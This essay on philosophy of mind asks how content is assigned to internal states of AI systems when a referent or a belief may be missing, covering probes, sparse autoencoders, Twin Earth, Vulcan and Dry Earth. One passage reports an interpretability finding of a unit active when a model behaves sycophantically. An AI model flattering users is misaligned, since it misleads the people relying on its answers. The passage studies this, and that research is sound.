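# Assigning content to the internal states of AI systems when the goal or belief may not exist

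## What content is, and two ways its target can be missing

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a thought, word or other state is what it is about. Content determines when a belief is true, when a desire is satisfied and when a word applies correctly. The term is deliberately vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* treats it as a rough synonym of "meaning". A theory of content tries to explain why a certain pattern in a brain or a computer is about cats rather than dogs, or about anything at all.

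The nature of content has become a practical question because researchers now look inside AI systems and describe what they find in terms of content. They may describe a state that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, a belief that some statement is false, or a goal. These descriptions are hardest to assess when the thing a state is supposed to be about does not exist, or when the system does not have the belief or goal attributed to it.

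### Vehicle, content, referent and attitude

Suppose a small neural network controls the front door of an office building. It receives sensor readings and typed messages from the guards, and it can lock or unlock the door or send somebody a reminder. Its engineers notice that one internal pattern of numbers appears whenever the door is locked, and they label the pattern "the door is locked".

The pattern of numbers is the vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries a content. If the engineers are right, its content is that the door is locked, which is true on some evenings and false on others. The referent is the thing in the world that the state picks out, here the door. The attitude is the role the content plays in the system. If the network believes that the door is locked, it sends no reminder. If it wants the door to be locked, it drives the bolt until the door is locked.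 It might also merely suppose that the door is locked, to work out whether people could leave in a fire.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks often conflate vehicle and content. These researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the network and sometimes for a property of its input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. What a model represents and which of its parts do the representing are separate research questions.

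In a neural network the vehicles are numbers. The network processes its input in a sequence of layers, and the numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The version of GPT-2, an early language model, in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) has 12 layers and passes 768 numbers from layer to layer for each short piece of text. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions in which the numbers can rise and fall together. Researchers often look for contents in directions because a single number tends to respond to many unrelated things. A linear probe tests for one content at a time, such as whether a door was locked. The researcher collects activations *x* from cases in which the door was locked and cases in which it was not, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b*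 so that *w·x + b* is positive for the locked cases and negative for the others. If the probe also sorts new cases correctly, the layer carries information about the lock. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that needs no such sorted cases and learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of candidate directions (about 32,000 for GPT-2's 768 numbers), using only a few at a time. Researchers then interpret a direction, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly or by changing it and observing what the model does.

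A successful probe doesn't settle what a state's content is. The door pattern correlates with a locked door, but also with a high reading on the bolt sensor and, in most offices, with the hours after 7 p.m. Suppose rain gets into the sensor and the pattern appears while the door is open. The network may have made a mistake about the door, or the pattern may only ever have meant that the sensor reads high, in which case there is no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to machine learning, arguing that a state correlates with far more things than it represents, so correlation alone cannot determine which of them it represents.

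The usual remedies add something to correlation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) finds two principles in most theories. One is the information principle, that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. The other is the use principle, that a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at. The two can support each other. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and fitted probes that read the positions of the tiles from its activations. They then altered the activations so that a black tile on one square read as white, and the network chose moves that suited a white tile there. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence of representation than the probe alone, and this seems right, because altering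 a pattern that merely accompanied the tile would not have changed the moves.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

Sensors, training histories and doors lie outside a network's activations. Philosophers have long disputed whether content itself depends on things outside the thinker, and most of that dispute goes back to a thought experiment in Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973), which he expanded in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

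Putnam attacked the pair of assumptions that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines extension, the set of things the word is true of.

1. Somewhere there is a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water", but it consists of a different compound with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ.
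2. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue.
3. Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ. His duplicate's word is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
4. The two men are therefore in the same psychological state while their words have different extensions, so the two assumptions cannot both hold.

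Putnam gives up the first assumption. In his words, "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

The argument depends on step 3, which Putnam defends by describing what happens when someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The speaker means, roughly, whatever is the same liquid as this and as most of the stuff that other people have called water. Scientists have to find out which liquids are the same, and that may take a very long time. An Earth traveller in 1750 would have wrongly called XYZ "water". The definition also assumes that the glass holds the right sort of stuff. If it holds gin, the definition doesn't apply and some fallback condition is used instead. The fallback matters on Dry Earth, a planet that has no liquid of the right sort.

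Not everyone accepts step 3. Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at a glass before modern chemistry could not have singled out H₂O, and that Putnam merely stipulates that it did. Experimental philosophers have since found that people's intuitions about such cases differ, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. A smaller flaw is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's duplicate cannot be exact. Putnam's companion example avoids this flaw. On Twin Earth, the pots that people call "aluminum" are made of molybdenum, and only a metallurgist could tell.

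Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the argument to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. His duplicate has never seen water or heard of it, so he does not share that belief.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, added a case in which the difference lies in the community rather than the chemistry. A patient with many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis also thinks, wrongly, that it has spread to his thigh, and his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and physical history, among doctors who also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments. He concludes that this man probably has no beliefs about arthritis.

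Externalism, which both cases support, is the view that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Internalism is the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker, so duplicates must share it. Jackson and Rey (1998), in *Mind and meaning*, describe narrow content as what individuals identical "from the skin in" would share in any environment. Wide content can differ between such individuals. Moderate internalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it, is a middle position on which a single belief has both kinds of content.

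Internalists have a causal argument, best known from Fodor. People act as they do because of what they believe and want, so content must help to cause behaviour. Oscar and his duplicate have the same causal powers, since either would do the same thing in front of the same tap. Their wide content differs, so the content that causes behaviour must be narrow. Burge replies that we often identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. We could reasonably distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could swap them. Gabriel Segal, who thinks that all content is narrow, argues instead from concepts such as *witch* and *ghost*. These have no referents that could supply their content, yet people reason with them and act on them, and he suspects that concepts with referents work the same way.

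Real cases like Twin Earth can arise more easily with software, because software is easy to copy. If the engineers install the entrance network in a second building, the same pattern can occur in both machines. An externalist can hold that the pattern is about the first building's door in one machine and the second building's door in the other, and that nobody could discover which by inspecting the numbers. An internalist will look for a content that the copies share, perhaps that the door attached to this bolt is locked. Chalmers accepts that externalism makes AI systems harder to interpret and suggests some ways around the difficulty. Interpreters can include facts about the surroundings in their input, or they can settle for narrow content. Where the facts are unavailable, they can also replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks loses little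 explanatory power. Language models add another difficulty, because they learn from text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this as the primary challenge for anyone who claims that the models' states are about the world and not only about words.

### A missing referent and a missing state

In both Putnam's and Burge's cases, the words pick out a real kind of substance or illness, and the man using them really has beliefs. In other cases, the substance or illness may not exist, or the supposed believer may not have beliefs.

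A referent is missing when a state exists but the thing it is supposed to be about does not. A word or concept whose referent is missing is an empty term. A target state is the belief, goal or other attitude that an observer attributes to a system, and it is missing when the system has no such attitude. The two failures are independent. To see this, suppose that the architect's drawings of the office show a rear door that the builders never made, and that the network's data include those drawings.

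| | The referent exists | The referent does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has the attributed state** | The network keeps track of the front door and acts on its record. A guard believes that the front door is locked. | The network has a record that the rear door is locked, and leaves that door out of its escape plans. A nineteenth-century astronomer believes that the planet Vulcan disturbs Mercury's orbit. |
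| **The system lacks the attributed state** | Engineers read "the front door is locked" from a pattern that only follows the clock and that the network never uses. A woman suspects that a colleague wants her job, and he does not. | Engineers read "the rear door is locked" from that same idle pattern. A father thinks that his son is afraid of a ghost, when the boy only wants to stay up late. |

The checks also differ. The engineers can establish that there is no rear door by walking round the building, but to find out whether the network has a belief about one, they have to change the pattern and see whether the escape plans change with it. An observer who does only one of these checks can be right about the door and wrong about the network, or vice versa.

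Some externalists can dispute the table's assumption that the two failures are independent. Gareth Evans held that a person who tries to think about *this cat* when there is no cat has only a "mock thought", which seems to have content but has none. This is a form of object-dependence, the claim that a concept could not exist unless its referent did. If this held for the rear door, the top right cell would still contain a vehicle that steers the escape plans, but no belief that the rear door is locked. Whenever the referent was missing, the state would be missing too.

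The bottom row depends on what it takes to have a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders the main theories by how much they require of a system's internal structure. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour as rational. A network with no internal record of the front door could therefore still count as believing that the door is locked, provided that attributing this belief predicted its behaviour well enough. Representationalism requires an internal representation with the right content and causal role. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires on almost all of the theories it considers. Williams and colleagues regard it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions in the sense that lying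 and deception require.

### From an active concept to an attitude

An observer who finds a real vehicle with real content may still not have found a belief or a goal. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false. Concepts, such as *kill* or *humans*, are the parts that make up propositions. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

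In his example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of its active concepts would look much the same either way. Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough to identify the system's attitude toward it. If a system represents that a certain group of people are unsuccessful, it might believe this, aim at it, give it a low probability or suppose it as the "if" part of a conditional. An observer who infers a goal from an active concept has skipped two steps, identifying the proposition and identifying the attitude, and the goal may turn out to be missing at either one.

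The tools tend to provide evidence of concepts, but not of beliefs or goals. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, a result Chalmers discusses in some detail. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. A little under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This is evidence that the unit carried information about the bridge and that the model used it, although other bridges could also activate the unit. The result therefore supports the claim that the model had a concept of the bridge, but not that it believed anything about the bridge or wanted anything to do with it.

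Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. A person can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, and Chalmers suggests that the unit may mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than a concept. He allows that the model might have had the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results do not make that clear.

Some work has recovered propositions from activations. Feng and colleagues (2024) used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a "binding" probe to match each name with its country, which let them recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Attitudes are harder to recover. Probes suit belief-like states because a researcher can check a statement against the facts and use the answers to train the probe. Goals have no obvious equivalent unless the researcher already knows what the system's goals are.

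Behaviour can help show whether a state is a belief or a goal. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In the office example, somebody could open the door by hand and watch the pattern. If the pattern was the network's belief that the door was locked, it should disappear once the sensors register the change. If it was a goal, it should persist and set the bolt moving again. The test is crude, since a network may have several goals or a faulty belief about the bolt, but it rightly examines what the state does and not only what it correlates with.

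Whether a system counts as having an attitude depends partly on which notion of attitude we choose. Chalmers proposes a generalized notion that does not require a mind. By that standard, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. A machine may therefore lack a goal in the sense of a human desire but still have one in the thermostat's sense. There is also a separate doubt about whether "belief" picks out anything real.

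## Vulcan and Ra, two names with no bearer

In the case of Vulcan, only the referent is missing. The planet did not exist, but nobody doubts that the astronomers who looked for it had beliefs and wanted to find something. Philosophers disagree about what the name "Vulcan" contributed to those beliefs.

### A planet inferred from Mercury's orbit

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of it. In 1859 Le Verrier applied similar reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets accounts for 527 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and Le Verrier found another 38 that it did not explain. As Sheehan and Misch (2016) recount in *A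 special centennial*, he concluded that some unknown mass lay inside Mercury's orbit. He first considered a ring of small bodies, because a single planet of the required mass would outshine Mercury and someone should have noticed it during an eclipse.

Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier claiming to have seen a small spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited the doctor unannounced, questioned him and came away convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit of just under 20 days. Sheehan and Misch also credit Le Verrier with the name "Vulcan", though according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* there is no record of who chose it.

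Nobody ever confirmed the sighting. During the eclipse of 1878, the American astronomer James Craig Watson thought he had found one such planet, and later claimed two, but a rival argued that he had only seen two known stars. Watson then began building an underground observatory in Wisconsin so that he could search close to the Sun in daylight. It was a cellar with a 56-foot tube running up through the hillside. He spent several thousand dollars of his own money on it and died before it was ready. His successor, Edward Holden, finished the observatory, but nobody ever saw a star from it. After his own search at the eclipse of 1883, Holden declared the non-existence of Vulcan "definitely settled". In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's extra motion, by then put at 43 arcseconds, without any planet.

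The name "Ra" comes into the argument through Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*. He imagines an ancient Egyptian, Ahmenphut, who prays to the sun god Ra to end a heat wave. Neither "Ra" nor "Vulcan" has a bearer, which is the usual word for the referent of a name. A theory of names therefore has three things to explain:

- **The denial.** "Vulcan does not exist" is true, and astronomers had to find it out. *Empty Names, Presupposition Failure and Metalinguistic Negation* notes that philosophers agree on little about empty names, but do agree that such sentences have a true reading.
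- **The difference.** "Vulcan" and "Ra" differ in meaning, although both refer to nothing.
- **The search.** Watson built his cellar because of something he believed about Vulcan.

### Senses and descriptions

Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's referent from its sense, which is roughly the way the name presents its referent. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but one presents it as the evening star and the other as the morning star. A name can also have a sense and no referent. Frege's example was a sentence about Odysseus being set ashore at Ithaca while asleep, which he held expresses the same thought whether or not Odysseus existed. Frege's distinction easily accounts for the difference between "Vulcan" and "Ra" and for Watson's search, since the names have different senses and Watson's plans involved only one of them.

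The denial is harder for Frege to explain. He held that a sentence's truth or falsity depends on the referents of its parts, so a sentence with an empty name ought to be neither true nor false. But "Vulcan does not exist" is plainly true. Frege sometimes supplied an artificial referent, such as the empty set, for a phrase that would otherwise have none. Russell objected in *On Denoting* (1905) that this avoids logical error without giving the right analysis. He also rejected Alexius Meinong's proposal that such phrases stand for objects that lack existence, since it would commit us to a round square that is both round and not round.

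Russell's own solution was to deny that a phrase like "the present King of France" stands for anything by itself. Only whole sentences containing it have a meaning. He analysed "the F is G" in words that we would now write as

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

or, in English, something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. He treated many names in the same way. "Apollo" becomes "the sun-god", and Russell later described "Romulus" as a truncated description of the person who killed Remus and founded Rome.

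Let F be "is a planet inside Mercury's orbit that causes Mercury's extra motion". Then "Vulcan does not exist" means

¬∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x))

which is true, and which nobody could have known just by understanding it. "Ra" differs from "Vulcan" because it abbreviates a different description. The description has to be fairly detailed, however. If "the sun-god" were enough, "Ra" would mean the same as "Apollo".

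To explain Watson's search, Russell can use a distinction of scope. Let G be "will be visible from the cellar". The sentence "Watson believed that Vulcan would be visible from the cellar" can mean either of two things:

- Watson believed that: ∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx).
- ∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Watson believed that Gx).

Russell says the name has a secondary occurrence in the first reading and a primary occurrence in the second. The second reading is false because there is no planet for Watson to have had a belief about. The first can be true, and it is enough to explain the cellar.

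It is hard to choose the right description. Le Verrier was looking for whatever disturbed Mercury. Lescarbault reported a body crossing the Sun that, by PBS's account, would have been too small to cause all of the disturbance. If both bodies had existed, the two descriptions would have picked out different things, yet the two men seem to have been discussing one supposed planet. Saul Kripke raised a related problem in the 1970s. We can say without contradiction that Aristotle never taught Alexander, so "Aristotle" can't mean "the teacher of Alexander".

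Barker (2007), reviewing Mark Sainsbury's book *Reference without Referents*, reports that Sainsbury turned the first problem into a dilemma. Either the description varies from speaker to speaker, and the name has no shared meaning, or it is something like "the thing called 'Vulcan'", which Sainsbury considers too sophisticated to attribute to ordinary speakers. Barker adds that the second option would give the same meaning to any two empty names with the same spelling. "Vulcan", for example, is also the name of the Roman god of the forge.

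### Names that mean their bearers

Kripke's arguments revived interest in Millianism, John Stuart Mill's view that a name has no meaning beyond its bearer. Braun's *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names* gives the example of "George W. Bush is human", which expresses a proposition that has Bush himself as a constituent. Millianism seems to fail for "Vulcan". The name has no bearer and so no meaning, and it is unclear how a sentence containing it could be true, differ in meaning from one containing "Ra", or express something that Watson believed.

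To fix the problem, Braun allows propositions with a gap where the bearer should be. *Braun Defended* (Walters, 2011) explains how this works. "Mercury exists" expresses the proposition ⟨{Mercury}, exists⟩, while "Vulcan exists" expresses ⟨{ }, exists⟩. A simple proposition of this kind is true if something fills the braces and has the property, and false otherwise, so "Vulcan exists" is false. Its negation, ⟨⟨{ }, exists⟩, NEG⟩, is true.

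But "Ra does not exist" expresses the same gappy proposition. Braun answers that people can believe one proposition in different ways. Somebody who accepts "Ra does not exist" is in a different mental state from somebody who accepts "Vulcan does not exist". The two states are different vehicles for the same content, and they lead to different inferences and actions.

Watson believed that Vulcan was a planet and that Vulcan was close to the Sun. On Braun's account, the contents of these beliefs were ⟨{ }, is a planet⟩ and ⟨{ }, is close to the Sun⟩. Nothing in these contents connects the planet with the thing close to the Sun, so the vehicles must explain why Watson combined the beliefs and looked for a planet there. An internalist will say that this organising role is what narrow content was supposed to be. Braun can refuse to call it content, but he still needs it to explain the search.

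Walters also discusses an objection from Zuzanna Gnatek. Two sentences that express the same proposition should be true in the same possible circumstances, but surely Vulcan could have existed when Ossian, a legendary poet, did not. Only one of the two denials would then have been true. Walters replies that many philosophers deny that Vulcan could have existed. A planet could have fitted everything astronomers said about Vulcan, but it would not have been Vulcan. Gnatek also points out that "Holmes is a fictional character" is true while "Vulcan is a fictional character" is false. Walters answers that "Holmes" may refer to the character, in which case it is not empty. These replies seem adequate answers to Gnatek, although Walters stops short of endorsing Braun's theory. *Nazwy puste w teorii bezpośredniego odniesienia*, a Polish paper on Braun, raises a different worry, that he has to accept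 that some beliefs express no proposition.

### Thoughts that need an object

Gareth Evans and John McDowell kept Frege's senses but held that the sense of an ordinary name depends on its bearer. The kind of rule they would use to state a name's meaning shows why. *Proper Names and Practices* gives the example "'Hesperus' refers in English to Hesperus", which can be true only if "Hesperus" refers to something. No rule of this form is true for "Vulcan", so someone who uses that name sincerely has only what Evans calls a mock thought.

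This view has trouble explaining the denial "Vulcan does not exist", because if "Vulcan" expresses nothing, the whole sentence appears to express nothing either. Evans suggested that the speaker goes along with a pretence that the named thing exists while indicating that it is only a pretence. This explanation fits "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" better than it fits Holden's denial, because Holden was reporting the result of an eclipse expedition.

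Evans and McDowell can explain Watson's search by crediting him with other thoughts. He believed that there was a planet inside Mercury's orbit and that somebody with the right telescope could see it. These general thoughts don't depend on any particular planet, and they are enough to explain the cellar. Ahmenphut had different general thoughts, about a god who controlled the Sun.

But if general thoughts are enough here, they should also be enough to explain the search for Neptune. Le Verrier inferred Neptune and Vulcan by much the same method, and it is odd to say that he had a thought about a particular planet in 1846 but only seemed to have one in 1860. One reply is that the bearer matters more after the discovery. Once Galle had Neptune in view, he followed that planet with his telescope, and not just anything that fitted Le Verrier's calculations.

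Evans also made an exception for names introduced by description. He proposed "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip, and thought it would be meaningful even if nobody had invented it. "Vulcan" might be a name of this kind, meaning whatever planet disturbs Mercury, or it might have been an attempt to name the particular thing that Lescarbault saw. We can't tell from the history which it was, and Watson would have dug his cellar to search for Vulcan on either reading.

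### Conditions without referents

Sainsbury's theory is an attempt to keep names non-descriptive without requiring them to have bearers. A sentence can be meaningful without being true, provided that there are conditions under which it would be true. In the same way, Sainsbury argues, a name can be meaningful without referring, provided that it has a reference condition. For "Vulcan" the condition is

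∀x ("Vulcan" refers to x ↔ x = Vulcan)

so that anything is the referent of the name if and only if it is Vulcan.

In ordinary logic, this condition would imply that Vulcan exists. We could put "Vulcan" in place of x, and since "Vulcan = Vulcan" would be a logical truth, it would follow that "Vulcan" refers to Vulcan. Sainsbury therefore uses negative free logic, in which a name may be empty and every simple sentence with an empty name is false, including "Vulcan = Vulcan". The condition remains true because "Vulcan" refers to nothing that exists and nothing that exists is Vulcan, so both sides of the condition are false for every x.

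"Vulcan exists" is then false and its negation is true. The negation is informative because a person can understand the condition without knowing whether anything meets it. Barker finds it odd that Sainsbury counts "Vulcan is non-existent" as necessarily false. This follows if "non-existent" is a predicate like any other, but to most people the sentence sounds like another way of saying, truly, that Vulcan does not exist.

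Sainsbury has a harder time explaining how "Vulcan" differs from "Ra". Nothing is Ra, so it is equally true that "Vulcan" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Ra. Sainsbury acknowledges the parallel problem for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" but argues that the matching condition is still better, because a theory of meaning is supposed to yield correct reports of what speakers say, and Watson never said anything about Ra. This argument presupposes that the names differ without explaining why. The explanation has to come from another part of Sainsbury's account, which says that a name belongs to a practice that begins with an act of naming and passes from speaker to speaker. "Vulcan" and "Ra" belong to practices with different origins.

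On this account, a newcomer joins a practice by intending to use the name for whatever, if anything, the people around him use it for. Barker doubts that this is enough when the name is empty, because the newcomer's use then has no referent to match or fail to match. García Ramírez (2016) argues in *No Reference Without Referents* that Sainsbury does not give empty and non-empty names the uniform treatment he promises.

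To describe Watson's search for Vulcan, Sainsbury can take belief reports at face value. *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About* (Dumitru and Kroon, 2008) gives the example of the report that many children believe Santa Claus will bring them presents, which Sainsbury counts as literally true. "Watson believed that Vulcan was close to the Sun" can be true in the same way, although "Vulcan was close to the Sun" is false. This seems the most natural description of Watson. It gives him a belief with a content and doesn't depend on finding one description that every astronomer had in mind.

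### Explaining a prayer

Segal uses Ahmenphut to argue that psychology needs a kind of content other than reference:

1. Reference is a real relation, which holds only if both the concept and its referent exist.
2. Ahmenphut prayed to Ra because he believed that Ra was responsible for the Sun and so had the most control over the temperature.
3. His concept of Ra contributed some content to that belief, and the belief motivated the prayer.
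4. Ra does not exist, so what the concept contributed was not its reference.
5. Some content is therefore not reference.

The argument from Ra is separate from the causal argument for narrow content that Fodor made famous. Segal thinks the causal argument fails, because sciences often classify things by their relations to other things. For example, an exact duplicate of Jupiter that did not orbit a star would not be a planet, and this is not a flaw in astronomy. The argument from Ra relies only on the fact that we explain the prayer by what Ahmenphut believed, and not on any general claim about science.

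A Millian has to reject step 3 and say that the mental state motivated the prayer without any content from the name. A non-Millian externalist can accept the whole argument, because the conclusion leaves open whether the other content is narrow. Segal tentatively exempts names and demonstratives from his internalism, because he thinks they have wide content as well as narrow.

He explains the exception by contrasting two names, "Nefertoti" and "Zippy". An archaeologist called Lara reads about Nefertoti, an Egyptian priestess, in a papyrus, follows up other records and finds her remains near Luxor. "Zippy" is a name somebody introduced for the inventor of the magnifying glass.

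- "Nefertoti" refers to Nefertoti.
- ∀x ("Zippy" refers to x ↔ x alone invented the magnifying glass).

The statement about Nefertoti is a report of reference, so it can be true only if she existed and a chain of uses connects her with Lara. The statement about Zippy gives a reference condition, which holds even if no single person invented the magnifying glass. Sainsbury would also give "Nefertoti" a condition, but one without a description. His account differs from one that treats every empty name like "Zippy" mainly over whether an empty name can have a condition without a description.

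If it can, the externalist has a good reply to Segal. Sainsbury holds that a practice of using a name is either essentially tied to one referent or essentially empty. Suppose Ahmenphut has a duplicate on another planet, where "Ra" began as the name of a real queen whom later generations worshipped. The two men say the same prayer in the same state of mind, but only the duplicate's name has a referent, and Ahmenphut's never could have one. The content of Ahmenphut's "Ra" would then depend on the name's history, which is outside his head, even though the name is empty. Sainsbury was not writing against Segal, but his theory shows how someone can accept the argument from Ra and remain an externalist.

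Segal could answer that the history doesn't help explain the prayer. In a variation on his story, Lara's papyrus is a fake by somebody who had never heard of Nefertoti and came up with the name by chance. Lara still goes to Luxor and finds the real Nefertoti's remains, and her desire has the same causal powers as before, although strictly it was not a desire to find Nefertoti. The origin of the name affects whether she gets what she wanted, but not what she does. Segal thinks that reference still matters in psychology, because somebody whose concept refers to a real thing can usually learn about it and so is more likely to succeed. This fits the case of the astronomers, whose beliefs explain why they looked for both Neptune and Vulcan. They found only Neptune because Vulcan doesn't exist.

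The externalist has another reply that doesn't depend on Sainsbury. Even if "Vulcan" is short for a description, the description mentions Mercury and the Sun. A duplicate of Watson in another solar system would be looking for a planet near a different star, so his beliefs would differ in content. Segal can accept this, since "Mercury" and "the Sun" name real things and he allows such names to have wide content. He can't accept it for general words such as "planet" or "water". To show that their content is narrow, he needs a further argument about what "water" would mean in a place without water.

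## What "water" means on a planet without water

Segal sets his further argument on Dry Earth, a planet where everybody talks about "water" but there is none. Boghossian had already used the same planet for an argument in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori* (1997).

On Dry Earth the rivers and taps are dry, but everyone shares a mirage of a clear, tasteless liquid, which they seem to drink and wash in and which they call "water". Oscar has a duplicate there, Dry Oscar, with the same experiences and interior monologue. (As on Twin Earth, we have to ignore the water in human bodies.) Boghossian concedes that this is far-fetched, but he points out that "phlogiston" and "caloric" were also words for substances that turned out not to exist, and that Dry Earth differs from those cases mainly in how widespread the error is.

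An internalist can say that "water" has the same content for Oscar and Dry Oscar, because they are the same inside. An externalist has to explain what Dry Oscar means by "water" in some other way, and Boghossian and Segal each argue that no good explanation is available.

### Boghossian's argument

Boghossian is arguing against people who combine externalism with a traditional view of self-knowledge, that we can know a priori what we are thinking. In this debate "a priori" means without investigating the world around us, so introspection counts. Somebody who held both views, he argues, could reason like this:

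1. I could not have the concept *water* unless there were water.
2. I do have that concept.
3. So there is water.

The reasoning is valid, but nobody can know a priori that water exists, so one of the premises must be false or not knowable a priori. Premise 2 follows from the traditional view of self-knowledge, so the argument depends on premise 1.

Boghossian first argues that an externalist must accept premise 1 as true. Oscar can't have acquired the concept just from the role that "water" plays in his thinking, because his Twin Earth duplicate's word plays the same role and expresses a different concept. He can't have worked it out from chemistry, because he doesn't know any. He might have learned it from other people, but then the conclusion would become "either water exists or other people with the concept do", and nobody can know that a priori either.

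To show that Oscar can also know premise 1 a priori, Boghossian lists what a Twin Earth experiment takes for granted:

- Water and XYZ are different substances.
- The word "water" aims to name a natural kind, such as a chemical substance.
- The speakers have no views about the chemistry of the liquid.
- The concept is atomic, which means that it has no other concepts as parts. *Albino tiger*, by contrast, is a compound concept.
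- Concepts with different referents are different concepts.

Believers in narrow content reject the last of these, so they can agree with Putnam about Twin Earth without becoming externalists. Externalists accept them all. Boghossian thinks Oscar can tell by reflection what his word is meant to name, whether he knows any chemistry, and whether his concept has parts.

The list doesn't require the word to name anything. We could run the experiment on an empty word by imagining another planet where the same word applies to some liquid, since the two words would still have different extensions. This creates a difficulty for Boghossian, because if an empty word can pass the test, Oscar can't infer that water exists from the fact that "water" passes it. For all he can tell, *water* is the concept that the word expresses when there is no water. Boghossian uses Dry Earth to rule out this possibility.

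He begins by separating two claims that are easy to confuse. Write r(*w*) for the referent of a word and c(*w*) for the concept it expresses. Externalists say that concepts are individuated by their referents:

if r(*w*₁) ≠ r(*w*₂), then c(*w*₁) ≠ c(*w*₂).

In the same notation, object-dependence means that if r(*w*) does not exist, neither does c(*w*). Someone can accept that words with different referents express different concepts and still allow an empty word to express a concept, as long as no word with a referent expresses the same one. Boghossian insists on this distinction but argues that externalists are committed to object-dependence anyway, because Dry Oscar's concept would have to be either compound or atomic, and they can accept neither.

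Suppose that Dry Oscar's concept is compound, something like *the clear, tasteless liquid that flows in the taps and rivers around here*. Boghossian finds this the natural thing to say, since Dry Oscar's word then has a definite meaning even though nothing fits it. But externalists hold that Oscar's concept, on Earth, is atomic. Oscar and Dry Oscar use the word in exactly the same way, and Boghossian thinks that whether a concept has parts must depend on what is in the thinker's head, so the presence or absence of water can't make one concept atomic and the other compound.

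If Dry Oscar's concept is atomic, it should be possible to say what liquid it would apply to. On Earth, the substance that people have been calling "water" determines the answer, but Dry Earth has no such substance. Boghossian concludes that there is no fact about what the concept would apply to, and so no fact about what Dry Oscar says with "Water is wet". Externalists require a concept to have definite conditions of application, so by their own standards Dry Oscar has no concept. If Oscar can work this out without empirical investigation, he can also infer from having the concept that water must have existed at some time.

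Stephen Schiffer offered Boghossian a parallel argument. If I have toothache, then teeth exist; I have toothache; therefore, teeth exist. Nobody would conclude from this that we know about teeth by introspection. Boghossian replies that we learn by introspection only that we have a toothachey sort of pain. A toothless man who insisted he had toothache would, he says, be wrong. An externalist could similarly say that Oscar learns by introspection only that he is having a watery sort of thought. But this would give up the claim worth saving, that Oscar knows what he is thinking.

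Martin Davies and Crispin Wright offer another response, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013). They allow that Oscar can know both premises a priori, but deny that his justification for them carries over to the conclusion, because the reasoning in some sense presupposed the conclusion. Ball (2007) notes in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* that some externalists even accept the conclusion and regard it as a refutation of scepticism about the external world.

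Ball thinks Boghossian has no good reason for premise 1. Putnam's story shows only that one group of people without water lacks the concept *water*, not that everyone without water must lack it. In 1982 Burge imagined a version of Dry Earth where chemists know about hydrogen and oxygen and theorise that the liquid they seem to see is H₂O. He thought these people would have the concept.

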